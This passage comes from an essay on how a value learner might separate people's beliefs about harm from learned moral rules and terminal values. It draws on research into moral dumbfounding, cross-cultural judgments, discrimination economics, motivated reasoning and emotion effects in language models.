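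The online results are evidence that pressure from an interviewer isn't the whole explanation for dumbfounding, since nobody interviewed these participants. In an earlier interview study by McHugh and colleagues, the rate of admitting to having no reason was 17%, about the same as online. But the questionnaires still included counterarguments, which participants might have taken to mean that they couldn't cite harm as a reason.

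McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, ran the task in other countries. The siblings' act dumbfounded 17% of 42 students in China and 18% of 181 Indian participants, meaning they thought it was wrong but could give no reason. The story about eating part of a cadaver dumbfounded 31% of the same Chinese group, 38% of a second group of 123 Chinese students and 24% of the Indian participants. A third sample, mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, read milder stories. In that sample, 9% were dumbfounded by a man who breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave, and 16% by a family that eats its dead dog.

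The Chinese and Indian studies did not ask what harm people believed in, but they also used a story in which someone pushes a man off a bridge to his death to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. In India, 26% of participants called this wrong and said they could not think of a reason, a higher rate than for the siblings. Nobody could have thought the push was harmless. Saying "I can't think of a reason" is therefore weak evidence of whether a person believes in harm, and a value learner should not take it as a sign that the person is relying only on a rule or a terminal value.

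### The widow who eats fish

American students readily think of the harms on Royzman and colleagues' list, such as emotional damage and inbreeding. But a researcher who does not share a respondent's beliefs about the world may not know which harms to ask about. The best-known dispute over this began in the 1980s, when the anthropologist Richard Shweder, with Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller, compared people in Hyde Park, Illinois, with people in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in the Indian state of Orissa. After preliminary field work, they drew up a list of transgressions that included a widow eating fish and an eldest son having his hair cut the day after his father's death. Hindu informants condemned the widow's eating fish as a serious moral wrong, while Americans saw nothing wrong with it.

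This challenged the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who defined moral transgressions as those that involve harm, injustice or the violation of rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes his experiments, in which young children reacted very differently to one child hitting another and to a child wearing pajamas to school. Shweder, and later Haidt, argued that Turiel's definition "does not travel well". A widow's dinner seems to involve none of the three, but the people of Bhubaneswar treated it as a moral matter.

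Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied in 1987 that the informants did see a victim. People in their community believed that fish was a "hot" food that arouses sexual desire, and that a widow who ate it would offend her dead husband's spirit. On this reading, the Americans and the Indians agree that it is wrong to injure a husband, but disagree about whether a dead husband can be injured.

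Suppose a man in Bhubaneswar condemns the widow with a strength of 6. He believes with probability p = 0.6 that her meals injure her husband's spirit, and he gives that injury a weight of 10, so his harm belief accounts for his whole condemnation (0.6 × 10 = 6). If the interviewer's list of harms includes only the widow's health and the family budget, he will truthfully answer that he expects none of them. A value learner will then set p to zero and attribute all 6 points to a rule or a terminal value.

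People outside temple towns hold such beliefs too. Royzman and colleagues make a similar point about the cadaver story. In a 2002 study by Jesse Bering, undergraduates described the state of mind of a man who had just died in a car crash. Even some who said that consciousness ends at death said that at some level he knew he was dead. A student who half-believes this may feel that the woman in the cadaver story is mistreating someone, but may find the idea too childish to mention to an experimenter.

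If we may always suppose an invisible victim, no condemnation could count against the view that morality is about harm, so we need evidence that the particular person believes in the victim. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) compared harm and emotion as predictors of moral judgment, using stories such as one about a woman who cleans her toilet with a flag. Their 360 participants were adults and children of high and low social status in Brazil and the United States. Students at elite universities mostly treated the acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most of the others condemned the acts morally, and their emotional reactions predicted their judgments better than their views about harm did. This is evidence against Turiel's answer for those stories, provided that the participants understood "harm" to include any unseen harm they believed in.

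Royzman and colleagues gave the flag story to 26 students at the University of Pennsylvania. The 27% who called the act morally wrong talked about respect for the nation's history and for what the flag represents. They do not seem to have had a hidden victim in mind.

Developmental psychologists call a factual belief on which a moral judgment depends an informational assumption. For example, two parents who both want what is good for their children may disagree about whether spanking is wrong because one thinks it teaches children to behave and the other thinks it only hurts them. Cecilia Wainryb's *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments* (1991) reports experiments on such beliefs. Psychologists who emphasize intuition reply that people adopt these beliefs to justify verdicts they have already reached.

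Researchers also have to put this question to individuals. In *Moral Development in Culture*, Wainryb criticizes psychologists who describe a whole society as having one moral outlook, because people within a society disagree, often according to how much power they have. In research among the Druze, a religious community in the Middle East, most of the women and girls said that the demands of husbands and fathers were unfair and violated their rights. Many still described good reasons to obey, since a woman who refused might be divorced, thrown out of the house or beaten.

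The widow's case could involve the same kind of harm belief as these women's answers. Someone may say that a widow should not eat fish because of what the neighbors will do to her if she does. That harm is real, but it comes from other people enforcing the rule. If a value learner records only that the respondent expects harm, it may recommend keeping the rule to protect widows, when the respondent would rather be rid of it. Asking who would do the harm can show whether the respondent expects it from the neighbors or from eating the fish itself.

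### Who can be hurt

More recent work measures whether people see victims that others don't. Schein and Gray (2017), in *The theory of dyadic morality*, propose that people judge acts by comparing them with a mental template in which an agent damages a vulnerable victim. They think the template has an innate basis but culture also shapes it, so people with the same template can see victims in different acts.

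Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, in *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, apply this to American politics. They measure "assumptions of vulnerability", beliefs about who or what is especially easy to victimize. Their brief questionnaire covers the environment, "the Othered" (groups that face prejudice), the powerful and the divine. Across eight studies, the answers helped explain disagreements between liberals and conservatives about issues such as abortion, immigration, sacrilege and policing. They were also related to people's implicit attitudes and their behavior toward charities.

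Liberals tended to see others as either very vulnerable or hardly vulnerable at all, while conservatives saw people as more alike in how easily they can be hurt. Someone who thinks police officers are as exposed to mistreatment as anyone else will see different victims in a news story than someone who thinks officers' power protects them. The "divine" theme covers the possibility, which interviewers miss in Bhubaneswar, that a person who thinks God can be wronged sees a victim in sacrilege.

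All the participants lived in the United States and most of the samples were not nationally representative, so we do not know whether the four themes would apply in other countries. The ratings are also hard to translate into the terms of our model. A respondent who calls immigrants especially vulnerable may think that people mistreat them often, which is a belief about probability. She may instead think that mistreatment harms them more than it harms others, or she may be expressing how much she cares about them, which is a value.

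A similar problem affects ratings of harm in general. Womick and colleagues report that when people rate harm and wrongness on the same kind of scale, their harm ratings predict their wrongness ratings extremely well, even for acts designed to be harmless. They take this as support for the view that moral judgment is based on harm. But by harm they mean victimization, rather than injuries like a stubbed toe, and "victimized" already suggests that somebody did something wrong. Some respondents may in effect be rating wrongness twice. Ruth might rate the siblings' act as very harmful even though she expects nothing bad to happen to anyone.

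### How to ask

These findings suggest some rules for measuring harm beliefs. The right-hand column describes what an interviewer would notice if the problem were present.

| Rule | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Ask for the respondent's own verdict | She explains it by what "people" think, or says that she doesn't share it |
| Ask what she thinks would happen, separately from what the story says | She can repeat that nobody was hurt, but predicts trouble later |
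| Ask about specific events instead of "harm" | She rates the harm as high but cannot name a victim or an injury |
| Ask how likely each event is and how bad it would be | People who approve and people who condemn give the same answers |
| Let her name victims before showing her a list, and include the dead, spirits and God in the list | She reports no harm but mentions souls or sin in her comments |
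| Ask about beliefs before making any counterargument | She drops reasons that the argument did not address |
| Separate the belief questions from the verdict, and vary their order | The answers depend on which came first |
| Let her answer in private | She says one thing aloud and writes another |

A question about frequency can cover several of the points about wording. The interviewer might ask Nora to imagine 100 pairs of siblings who did exactly what Julie and Mark did, and say how many would be estranged ten years later. If she says 60, we can estimate p for estrangement as 0.6. The interviewer can then ask about Julie and Mark themselves. If Nora accepts that these two will be fine but still says 60 for the hundred pairs, she has accepted the stipulation and objects to the risk, as people object to the risk taken by the drunk driver who gets home safely. Asking "Are you able to believe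 that there will be no bad consequences?" can't separate her belief about Julie and Mark from her belief about the general risk, and would get the same "no" from a person who thinks harm is certain as from one who puts it at 20%.

The interviewer can ask her to compare how bad estrangement would be with how bad something unrelated to incest would be, such as an inheritance quarrel that splits a family. Her answer gives a rough idea of h without using her verdict on the siblings.

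The order of questions can affect the answers, even when the questions are simple. In McHugh and colleagues' second study, people rated a risky activity in general more harshly if they had not yet answered the questions about boxing or contact sports. Those examples seem to have reminded people of risks they accept. For the same reason, an interviewer who starts by listing everything that could go wrong for Julie and Mark may create some of the beliefs the interview is meant to measure.

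The hardest problem of timing is that people may adjust their beliefs to fit a verdict they have just given. Leaving several weeks between the two questions makes this less likely, but it also gives people time to change their minds about the facts, and they may still judge the siblings again when they reread the story. Another safeguard is to ask a random half of the respondents only about the likely consequences, as Royzman and colleagues did in their first study. If those who have given a verdict expect more harm on average than those who haven't, the difference suggests how much of the reported belief serves to justify the verdict. This comparison applies only to groups, so it can't show whether Nora in particular is exaggerating.

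Privacy helps people report beliefs that are embarrassing or dangerous to express. An American student may be reluctant to tell a psychologist that a corpse can be insulted, and could find it easier to tick a box on a form. A Druze woman who thinks a custom is unfair risks more by saying so, particularly if her husband is in the room. She may condemn another woman's disobedience in front of him because she is afraid, and an interviewer who took that condemnation as her own view would be mistaking her husband's view for hers.

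## Changing the belief and watching the verdict

Nora may sincerely expect sex between siblings to damage a family and still condemn it for some other reason. To find out whether her verdict depends on that belief, an experimenter has to change the belief and see whether the verdict changes too.

### Slope and remainder

If the experimenter changes only p in the model C = p·h + r + v, and measures p and C both before and after, two short calculations divide up the verdict:

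h = (change in C) ÷ (change in p)

r + v = C − p·h

The slope, h, is the weight the person puts on harm. The remainder, r + v, is what would be left if she were certain the act was harmless, and it comes from a learned rule and a terminal value.

Suppose three people all start with p = 0.6 and C = 6, and good evidence lowers p to 0.1 for each of them.

| Verdict afterward | Slope (h) | Share of the original 6 due to harm | Remainder (r + v) |
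|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Someone whose verdict falls to 1 objects only to harm. She still condemns a little because she still sees a 10% chance of harm. Someone whose verdict stays at 6 could be either Tomas or Ruth.

The method depends on measuring p again after trying to change the belief. Suppose the experimenter tells Nora that the act was harmless and assumes that p is now 0, when it has only fallen from 0.6 to 0.5. Her verdict drops from 6 to 5. The experimenter calculates a slope of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and a remainder of 5, and concludes that Nora mostly objects to the act itself. Her true slope is 10 and the remainder is 0.

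Small changes in belief give unreliable estimates of the slope, even when the experimenter measures those changes. If p falls by 0.1 and the measured drop in C could be off by half a point, Nora's slope could be anywhere from 5 to 15. If p falls by 0.5, the same error puts the slope between 9 and 11.

The calculation also assumes that the verdict changes linearly with p. Some people may regard any real chance of wrecking a family as unacceptable, so their verdict would stay at 6 when p is 0.1 and drop sharply only when p reaches 0.01. After one round of evidence, they would look just like Ruth. Another measurement with p close to zero would reveal the mistake, if the experimenter can get p that low.

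Finally, the evidence must not change r or v. If Tomas learned his rule at church and the reassuring report comes from a counselor at the same church, he may take the report as permission to drop the rule.

### Dislike or false belief in hiring

Economists who study discrimination have worked out this kind of procedure in the most detail. They traditionally distinguish employers who dislike a group from employers who correctly believe that its members are less productive on average. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (2020; final version in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, 2025), Bohren, Haggag and colleagues add employers whose beliefs about the group are false. They found 105 papers in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018 that tested for discrimination. Nearly half tried to separate dislike from belief, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were wrong.

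In their model, an employer sees an applicant's test score and hires anyone whose estimated ability reaches a certain standard. The estimate combines the score with the employer's opinion of the applicant's group, so members of a group she thinks little of need a higher score. Their formula can be rearranged as

required score = u + (τ / xη)·(u − m)

Here u is the employer's standard for the group, m is the average ability she believes the group has, and x is the number of tests. The symbol τ describes how closely she thinks people cluster around the group average, and η describes how accurate she thinks each test is.

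With the paper's example values of τ = 0.5 and η = 2, three employers can treat women identically for different reasons. All three hold men to a standard of 6 and believe men average 5, so a man needs to score 6.25 on a single test.

| Employer | Standard for women | Believed average for women | Score women need on one test | Average score women need over five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes hiring women | 6.4 | 5 | 6.75 | 6.47 |
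| Some dislike, lower opinion | 6.3 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 6.39 |
| No dislike, very low opinion | 6 | 3 | 6.75 | 6.15 |

Bohren and colleagues call the set of all such combinations an isodiscrimination curve. Hiring decisions based on one test can show which curve an employer is on, but not where she is on it. A researcher who knows that women really average 4.5, and assumes that employers know it too, would calculate a standard of 6.3 for all three and wrongly attribute a dislike to the last employer.

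One remedy is to give employers more information about each applicant. With five tests, men need an average score of 6.05. The employer with no dislike requires women to average only 0.10 more, because the scores have largely replaced her opinion of the group. The employer who dislikes hiring women still requires 0.42 more. Comparing what an employer requires under two amounts of information is enough to calculate her standard, but it doesn't show whether she thinks the group's average is low or thinks the tests are less accurate for its members. The extra information must be of the same kind. Adding a school record to a test score doesn't work, because she may trust school records more for one group than for the other.

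The other remedies are to ask employers what they believe and to tell them the truth. Bohren and colleagues tried both in an online experiment. They had 589 people in the United States and India answer 50 math questions. Another 577 people, acting as employers, each saw 20 of these workers' profiles and named the most they would pay to hire each one. The profiles gave age, gender, country and trivia such as a favorite movie, but no scores. An employer who hired a worker got one cent for each of the worker's correct answers, so the wage offers can be compared directly with the scores.

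| Comparison | Gap in wage offers (cents) | Gap in actual scores | Gap in scores employers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian workers minus American workers | 2.14 | −0.65 | 2.72 |
| Men minus women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 |
| Workers up to 33 minus older workers | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.84 |

Americans scored slightly better than Indians but got lower offers. Employers expected Indian workers to get 2.72 more answers right, but offered them only 2.14 cents more. Bohren and colleagues conclude that false beliefs explain the whole gap and that any prejudice ran slightly against Indians. A researcher who assumed the employers' beliefs were accurate would attribute the gap to prejudice against Americans.

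That last point assumes that employers offered a full extra cent for each extra correct answer they expected. If caution led them to offer only 0.79 cents per answer, the supposed prejudice against Indians disappears. Employers also offered tea drinkers 0.52 cents more than coffee drinkers, a gap that nobody would call prejudice, though it is about as large as the one favoring the young.

Employers might have made up beliefs to justify the offers they had just made, so the researchers paid half of them generously for accurate predictions. Those employers gave nearly the same answers as the rest. The researchers then told all the employers the true average for each group and showed them ten more profiles. The advantage for Indian workers fell by half, from 2.14 cents to 1.07. The disadvantage for women grew from 1.05 cents to 1.69, because the true gap in scores was larger than employers had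 thought. These opposite changes are better evidence that beliefs mattered than a general decline in discrimination would have been, since employers who only wanted to look fair would have narrowed both gaps.

However, the researchers did not ask employers for their beliefs again, so the slope, and even the direction of the preference, depends on how far we assume those beliefs moved. If employers fully accepted the figures, the expected advantage of Indian workers went from 2.72 to −0.65. Offers then changed by only 0.32 cents for each answer of expected advantage, and the remainder is a preference of about 1.3 cents in favor of Indians. If employers moved only about a third of the way toward the true figures, the expected advantage fell by 1.07, the slope is 1, and the remainder is a preference of 0.58 cents against Indians.

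### From wages to verdicts

The isodiscrimination curve applies directly to condemnation, as do the warning about assuming that people's beliefs are accurate and the remedy of adding information. Nora could read a report from a family therapist who finds Julie and Mark doing well a year later, and then four more from the following years. Her general opinion of incest should matter less with each report about this couple, and any condemnation that remains after all five does not come from fear about how things turned out for them. It could still come from an objection to the risk they took, which no later report can remove. To test for that objection, the reports would have to describe what Julie and Mark could have known beforehand.

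In the wage experiment, the experimenters paid a cent per correct answer, so they knew what each expected answer should be worth to an employer and could subtract the value of the expected performance gap from the wage gap. Nobody sets a price on harm, so knowing that Nora puts the chance of harm at 0.6 doesn't tell us how much of her condemnation comes from that belief. For moral verdicts, we usually need to change the belief as well as ask about it.

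The experimenters could also grade the math tests, and had true averages to share. No comparable figures exist for incest between consenting adults. An experimenter could still use acts with better evidence, such as spanking, or describe a fictional society and its records. Fiction brings back the problem that readers may not accept the facts given in a story, but the experimenter can at least ask whether they do.

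Even true and reassuring facts can backfire. Bohren and colleagues warn that telling people a gap is smaller than they expected might increase discrimination by drawing attention to it. Likewise, someone who had never thought about estrangement may condemn the siblings more after learning that it happens to only five couples in a hundred.

### Reminding people of the risk

Stanley and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind on taboo acts, although they made harm more prominent instead of less. They first measured how expected harm relates to condemnation. In their version of the story, Julie and Mark are first cousins, a change meant to produce more varied verdicts. Among 238 online participants, those who thought harmful consequences were more likely also rated the act as more wrong (correlation 0.64). The correlation was 0.42 for a story about Jennifer, a lab assistant who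 eats part of a cadaver, and between 0.54 and 0.63 for four other stories, including one about a hiker who has sex with a dead coyote.

Disgust was correlated even more strongly with condemnation. In a second sample of 205 people, its correlation with the wrongness of the cousins' act was 0.80, compared with 0.61 for expected harm, and the correlation between disgust and expected harm was 0.66. These figures imply that among people who are equally disgusted, expected harm and wrongness correlate at only about 0.18, while among people who expect equal harm, disgust and wrongness still correlate at about 0.67. For Jennifer, the correlations are about 0.31 and 0.58. These results are more consistent with the reverse of Stanley and colleagues' own argument, which is that earlier evidence for disgust may really have reflected expected harm.

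Their final experiment tested whether harm causes condemnation. The 636 participants read about either the cousins or Jennifer. Half then read three ways the act could have caused harm but did not. For the cousins, the birth control could have failed, sex could have damaged their relationship, or family and friends could have found out. The other half read neutral alternatives, for instance that the trip could have been to Switzerland. All participants then rated how wrong the act was on a scale from 1 to 7.

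| Story | Average after neutral alternatives | Average after possible harms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cousins | 4.57 | 5.04 | 0.47 |
| Jennifer | 6.11 | 6.46 | 0.35 |

So thinking about possible harm raises condemnation somewhat. The estimate of the effect for the cousins is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.91, and many people's ratings of Jennifer had little room to rise.

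We can't calculate a slope from this experiment because participants rated only wrongness. The list may have raised p by persuading them that harm was more likely. But it contained no new facts, since everyone knows that condoms fail, so it may instead have raised h by making them take a familiar risk more seriously. The kind of harm also matters, because two of the three dangers on Jennifer's list were that somebody might see her or find out, and the harm in those cases comes largely from other people's condemnation, as it does when a widow is punished because her neighbors catch her eating fish.

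A larger problem for our purpose is that the experiment does not show how much condemnation would remain without the fear of harm. Raising p can reveal the slope, but to estimate the remainder we then have to extend the line a long way down to zero, past beliefs that nobody in the study held. Reassuring people is harder than alarming them, but it gets us closer to measuring that remainder.

Rampy (2015), in *Intuitions or Informational Assumptions?*, tried to vary people's beliefs about the world. In one study, American liberals and conservatives rated which considerations matter to right and wrong while imagining that they were in the United States, in Iran or in no particular country. In another, they read about the government of the United States, Iran or a fictional country called Kasbara violating a minority's rights. Neither group's moral judgments differed significantly between versions.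 Rampy takes this as support for psychologists who think that people judge intuitively and find the facts afterward.

The conclusion is stronger than the design allows. An unchanged verdict can't show whether the verdict depends on a belief if the belief didn't change either. A reader can think very differently of Iran and the United States and still expect a persecuted minority to suffer equally in both. To test whether the verdict depends on a factual belief about harm, the versions would have to differ in whether anybody gets hurt or how likely that is.

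### When the verdict comes first

A correlation between expected harm and condemnation could also arise because condemnation makes people expect harm. Suppose Ruth condemns incest for its own sake and, for each point of condemnation, adds 0.1 to the probability of harm she reports. With C = 6, she reports p = 0.6, the same as Nora. In a group of people like Ruth, expected harm would correlate perfectly with condemnation but have no effect on it.

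In *The myth of harmless wrongs in moral cognition* (2014), Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward argued that when an act seems wrong but has no evident victim, people regularly fill one in to fit the mental template of an agent and a victim. They call this dyadic completion. Participants in their experiments saw victims in supposedly harmless wrongs, and did so more readily when they had to answer quickly. If people invented the victims through careful rationalization, hurrying them should have produced fewer.

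This means people sincerely perceive a victim, but that perception may not produce their verdict. In *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Varshney (2026) writes the theory as equations in which perceived wrongness depends on the agent's intention and the victim's suffering. An act against something that cannot suffer, such as a rock, therefore has zero wrongness. In our model, this means the remainder is always zero. But Varshney also includes a "completion operator" that supplies a missing victim, such as society or the community. If Ruth still condemns the siblings after the experimenter has ruled out every harm to them, a defender of the theory can say she has supplied another victim. The experimenter can check this only by asking her who she now thinks suffers, and would have to accept "nobody" as a possible answer.

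People adjust beliefs about consequences as well as beliefs about victims. *What Dilemma?* (Liu and Ditto, 2013) argues that many people escape a conflict between principle and consequences by changing what they think the consequences are. *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* (Liu, Wojcik and Ditto) describes the evidence. Researchers asked more than 1,500 people to rate the inherent morality of capital punishment, stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching high school students about condoms, regardless of the consequences. On all four issues, people who considered the policy more immoral in itself also expected it to have more serious drawbacks and fewer benefits, and few saw themselves as facing a trade-off.

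The same pattern appeared in the case of the man on the bridge. People who thought it was inherently wrong to push him also thought he was less likely to stop the trolley and would suffer more pain. Because the case is invented, what they had read in the news can't easily explain the pattern.

The survey alone can't rule out that people's moral views came from their factual beliefs, since respondents may not be able to set consequences aside when a question asks them to. Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment, measuring people's views of capital punishment before and after they read an essay arguing either that it is inherently right or that it is inherently wrong. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other harm or benefit. The essays changed readers' moral views, and their factual beliefs moved in the same direction. People who read that execution is wrong became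 more inclined to think it kills innocent people and fails to prevent crime.

This is good evidence that values can affect factual beliefs. Some readers may have reasoned that a position with such a strong moral case is probably also right about the facts, which would be a poor inference but not wishful thinking. Either way, a value learner that treats every reported belief as the cause of a verdict will give too much weight to harm.

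Barron, Becker and Huck (2021), in *Motivated political reasoning*, found that asking people about their values can change their stated factual beliefs. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,500 Americans about six topics, including migration, abortion and animal welfare. Some participants only rated how likely factual statements were to be true, such as "Animals feel less pain than humans". Others first said how far they agreed with a related value, such as "It is wrong to eat animals".

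On average, the two groups' beliefs were almost identical. But in the group that considered the values first, people on the left and right had each moved toward the typical beliefs of their own side. The shift was nearly as large as the original difference between left and right. Researchers who compared only the averages would have concluded that asking for a verdict first has little effect on beliefs. To detect the effect in a study of condemnation, researchers need to know beforehand who tends to condemn and who tends to approve.

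Money had no such influence. In another version, participants saw a request to donate to related charities on the same screen as the questions. They could have justified keeping their money by adopting convenient beliefs, but they did not. Paying people for accurate answers may therefore do little to remove distortion that comes from values.

### Why evidence still works when beliefs are motivated

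The slope method still works when belief and condemnation influence each other, as long as the experimenter changes the belief with evidence and measures it afterward. Suppose a respondent has h = 5 and a terminal value of 3. Each point of her condemnation adds 0.05 to her probability of harm, and the evidence she knows adds another 0.3. Her probability of harm is then p = 0.6, and her condemnation is C = 6. The table shows what happens after a study removes the 0.3 or a purely moral argument halves her terminal value.

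| What she hears | New p | New C | Calculated slope | Calculated remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the act is safer than she thought | 0.2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| An argument that the act is not wrong in itself | 0.5 | 4 | 20 | −6 |

The evidence lowers her belief, which lowers her condemnation, which lowers her belief a little more. Dividing the total change in C by the total change in p still gives the right slope. The moral argument lowers her condemnation for a reason unrelated to harm, and this in turn lowers her belief somewhat. The same division then gives a slope four times too large, and a remainder which implies that she favors incest apart from the harm. Her verdict falls by 2 in both cases, so an experimenter who watched only the verdict would not notice the difference.

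Many real messages do both at once. A sympathetic documentary about a couple like Julie and Mark might show that their family is fine and also make the relationship seem less strange. A dry table of outcomes is better for measuring h, even if it persuades fewer people.

### Ignorance or motive

Bohren and colleagues suggest that giving people credible facts can separate those who are mistaken from those whose false beliefs hide a dislike. The mistaken people should change their behavior when they learn the truth, but the others probably won't. With moral verdicts, we should look separately at whether the belief changes and whether the verdict changes.

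| After reassuring evidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| She expects less harm and condemns the act less | Her verdict depended on a mistake about the facts |
| She expects less harm but condemns the act as much as before | Her verdict rests on a rule or a terminal value |
| She rejects the evidence and condemns the act as much as before | She distrusts the source, or she is protecting her verdict |
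| She gives up one feared harm and names another | The act worries her in several ways, or she is searching for a justification |

People who reject the evidence are the hardest to interpret. Murdock, writing for the University of California's newsroom, reports Ditto's account of a study, published in 1979, in which Stanford researchers showed people research on whether capital punishment deters crime and changed only its conclusion between readers. Readers thought the research was much better when it supported their own side. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What is right is right*, use the word "factualization" for building factual-sounding justifications for a moral evaluation, and a complaint about a study's sample size can serve that purpose well.

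But people can have good reason to doubt an unwelcome result. Someone with strong grounds for being 99% sure that a practice is dangerous should doubt a single study that finds it safe, just as most of us would doubt a study that found smoking harmless. An experimenter can reduce the ambiguity by having respondents like Nora rate the study's methods before they see the result, and then randomly showing them an alarming or a reassuring version. If people who start out at p = 0.6 accept the alarming result and find flaws only in the reassuring one, prior knowledge is a poor explanation, because they were not very sure to begin with.

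New harms need a similar check. Nora may have worried about estrangement, secrecy and pregnancy from the start but mentioned only estrangement. If she listed her fears before reading anything, the experimenter can see which are new. A harm she first mentions after the evidence has removed all the others is more likely to be a result of her verdict than a reason for it.

Ruth's verdict remains just as informative about her values when we find a motive behind her belief that incest causes harm. If she expects harm only because she condemns incest, her condemnation is still real, and correcting that belief will not remove it.

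### Disgust in language models

Emotion could affect both the belief and the verdict. Paul condemned the siblings in a moment of disgust, and if disgust also made him expect harm, he would look like Nora while the feeling lasted. Psychologists disagree about how much disgust affects moral judgments, and some have proposed that it affects them by making acts seem more harmful.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models show a similar pattern. They induced disgust in fairly small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, either by prompting the model to take on the emotion or by adding a pattern associated with disgust directly to its internal activity as it wrote. The models then read short stories about cruelty, cheating and taboo acts, including one about a man who eats his dog after a car has killed it, and rated five statements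 about each story from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the ratings for wrongness and deserved punishment into a condemnation score, and the ratings for harm and bad consequences into a harm score.

Without any induced emotion, stories with higher harm scores also had higher condemnation scores. Disgust raised condemnation overall and largely preserved this link, especially in models that reasoned before answering. This result does not show that disgust left judged harm unchanged. Tak and colleagues planned to test whether disgust raises condemnation, but their planned test of the harm score concerned sadness. For disgust, they report the link between the two scores but not whether judged harm itself shifted.

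Disgust could leave the correlation between judged harm and condemnation unchanged in two ways. Suppose three stories have harm scores of 1, 2 and 3 and condemnation scores of 2, 3 and 4. If disgust adds a point to condemnation alone, the condemnation scores become 3, 4 and 5 and the harm scores stay the same. If disgust adds a point to judged harm and condemnation rises with it, the condemnation scores are again 3, 4 and 5, but the harm scores become 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is perfect in both cases. In our model, disgust adds to the remainder in the first case and raises p in the second. Comparing the average harm scores with and without disgust would show which had happened.

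The experiment is also weak evidence about people. Models learn from human writing, in which disgusted people often condemn things, and Tak and colleagues observed that prompted models often used the emotion as a premise, in effect inferring that a disgusted person would answer this way. But models have a practical advantage for this kind of research. An experimenter can give the same model the same story with and without disgust, and with harm at 0.6 or at 0.1, without its earlier verdicts affecting later ones. Nora would remember saying "not OK" and might try to be consistent.

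## Telling a learned rule from a terminal value

Suppose Tomas and Ruth have both studied good evidence that the siblings Julie and Mark hurt nobody and took no risk, and both sincerely believe it. They still condemn the act with a strength of 6. In the model C = p·h + r + v, p is now zero, so r + v must be 6 for each of them, and more evidence that the act was harmless can't show how much of the 6 is r and how much is v. Tomas's 6 comes entirely from a learned rule (r) and Ruth's from a terminal value (v). Tomas might be glad to lose his rule, whereas Ruth would lose something she cares about if her value were removed.

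### How an act comes to seem bad in itself

In *Action, Outcome, and Value*, Cushman (2013) uses a distinction from machine learning to explain why people condemn acts apart from their results. A "model-based" program keeps a map of what leads to what and chooses actions by working out their consequences. A "model-free" program has no map and instead stores a value for each action in each situation. It picks the action with the highest value, then adjusts that value by part of the difference between it and the result. If the stored value is 1.3 and the result is 2.0, the program might raise the value to 1.5. It also treats a valuable action as if it were a reward, so value spreads backward from a goal to the steps that lead there. The program can therefore learn its way through a maze without storing where each step leads.

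Animals seem to learn in both ways. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it loses interest in the food, and put it back by the lever. Under some conditions the rat stops pressing, as we would expect if it had been pressing to get food. Under others it keeps pressing, which suggests that it has come to value pressing for its own sake.

Moral training could work similarly. Suppose a boy's parents scold him whenever he drops the flag, and each scolding is worth −10 to him. The value he assigns to dropping the flag starts at 0 and moves 30% of the way toward −10 with each scolding, so after five it is −8.3. From then on he is careful not to drop the flag, so he never finds out what would happen if he did, and the value stays at −8.3 even if his parents have long since stopped caring.

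Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adds that people can learn to attach negative value to an act through instruction as well as experience, and can retrain such values by imagining outcomes. If the boy vividly imagines dropping the flag with no bad result, the value he attaches to dropping it rises from −8.3 to −5.8, and after five such exercises it is −1.4. If Tomas's rule works like this, one piece of good news about Julie and Mark would leave most of it in place, but many harmless examples would gradually weaken it. An experimenter who measured his verdict only once might mistake a slowly changing habit for a terminal value.

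The best evidence that people attach value directly to acts comes from pretend violence. In a 2012 experiment by Cushman and others, people performed acts such as firing a fake gun at someone or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table, knowing that nobody would get hurt. Performing these acts narrowed their blood vessels, a sign of aversion, more than watching someone else do them. Later studies asked people how upset they would feel if they stabbed a fellow actor with a stage knife, or if they saw a football player break a leg. Discomfort with performing harmful-looking acts strongly predicted which harmful acts people condemned in moral dilemmas, even when the two tasks were two years apart. Discomfort with harmful outcomes predicted their judgments weakly or not at all.

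Cushman applies the same explanation to incest, arguing that people often condemn it even when they accept that it does no harm. That part of the case is weaker, because Royzman and colleagues found so few people who accept that it is harmless. *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (Ayars, 2016) raises further objections. People learn to avoid many acts that they don't consider wrong, such as touching a hot stove, so bad experiences with an act can't be enough to make people condemn it. There is also little evidence for a central prediction of the theory, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgments when all else is equal.

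Studying how people learn from examples may be part of how to tell a learned rule from a terminal value. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that people infer moral rules using the "size principle", which also helps explain how they learn word meanings. When several rules fit the examples, the narrowest gains the most support, because a broader rule would probably have produced more varied examples.

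Suppose a girl wonders whether adults object only to cutting up flags or to anything that upsets war veterans, and flag-cutting makes up a tenth of what upsets veterans. At first she thinks the broad rule, about veterans, is 20 times as likely as the narrow one, about flags. Each time she sees adults condemn flag-cutting, the odds shift by a factor of ten toward the narrow rule. After two examples the narrow rule is five times as likely, and after three it is 50 times as likely. She has reasoned well, but she has learned a rule about flags that leaves out veterans, even if the adults objected only because flag-cutting upsets veterans.

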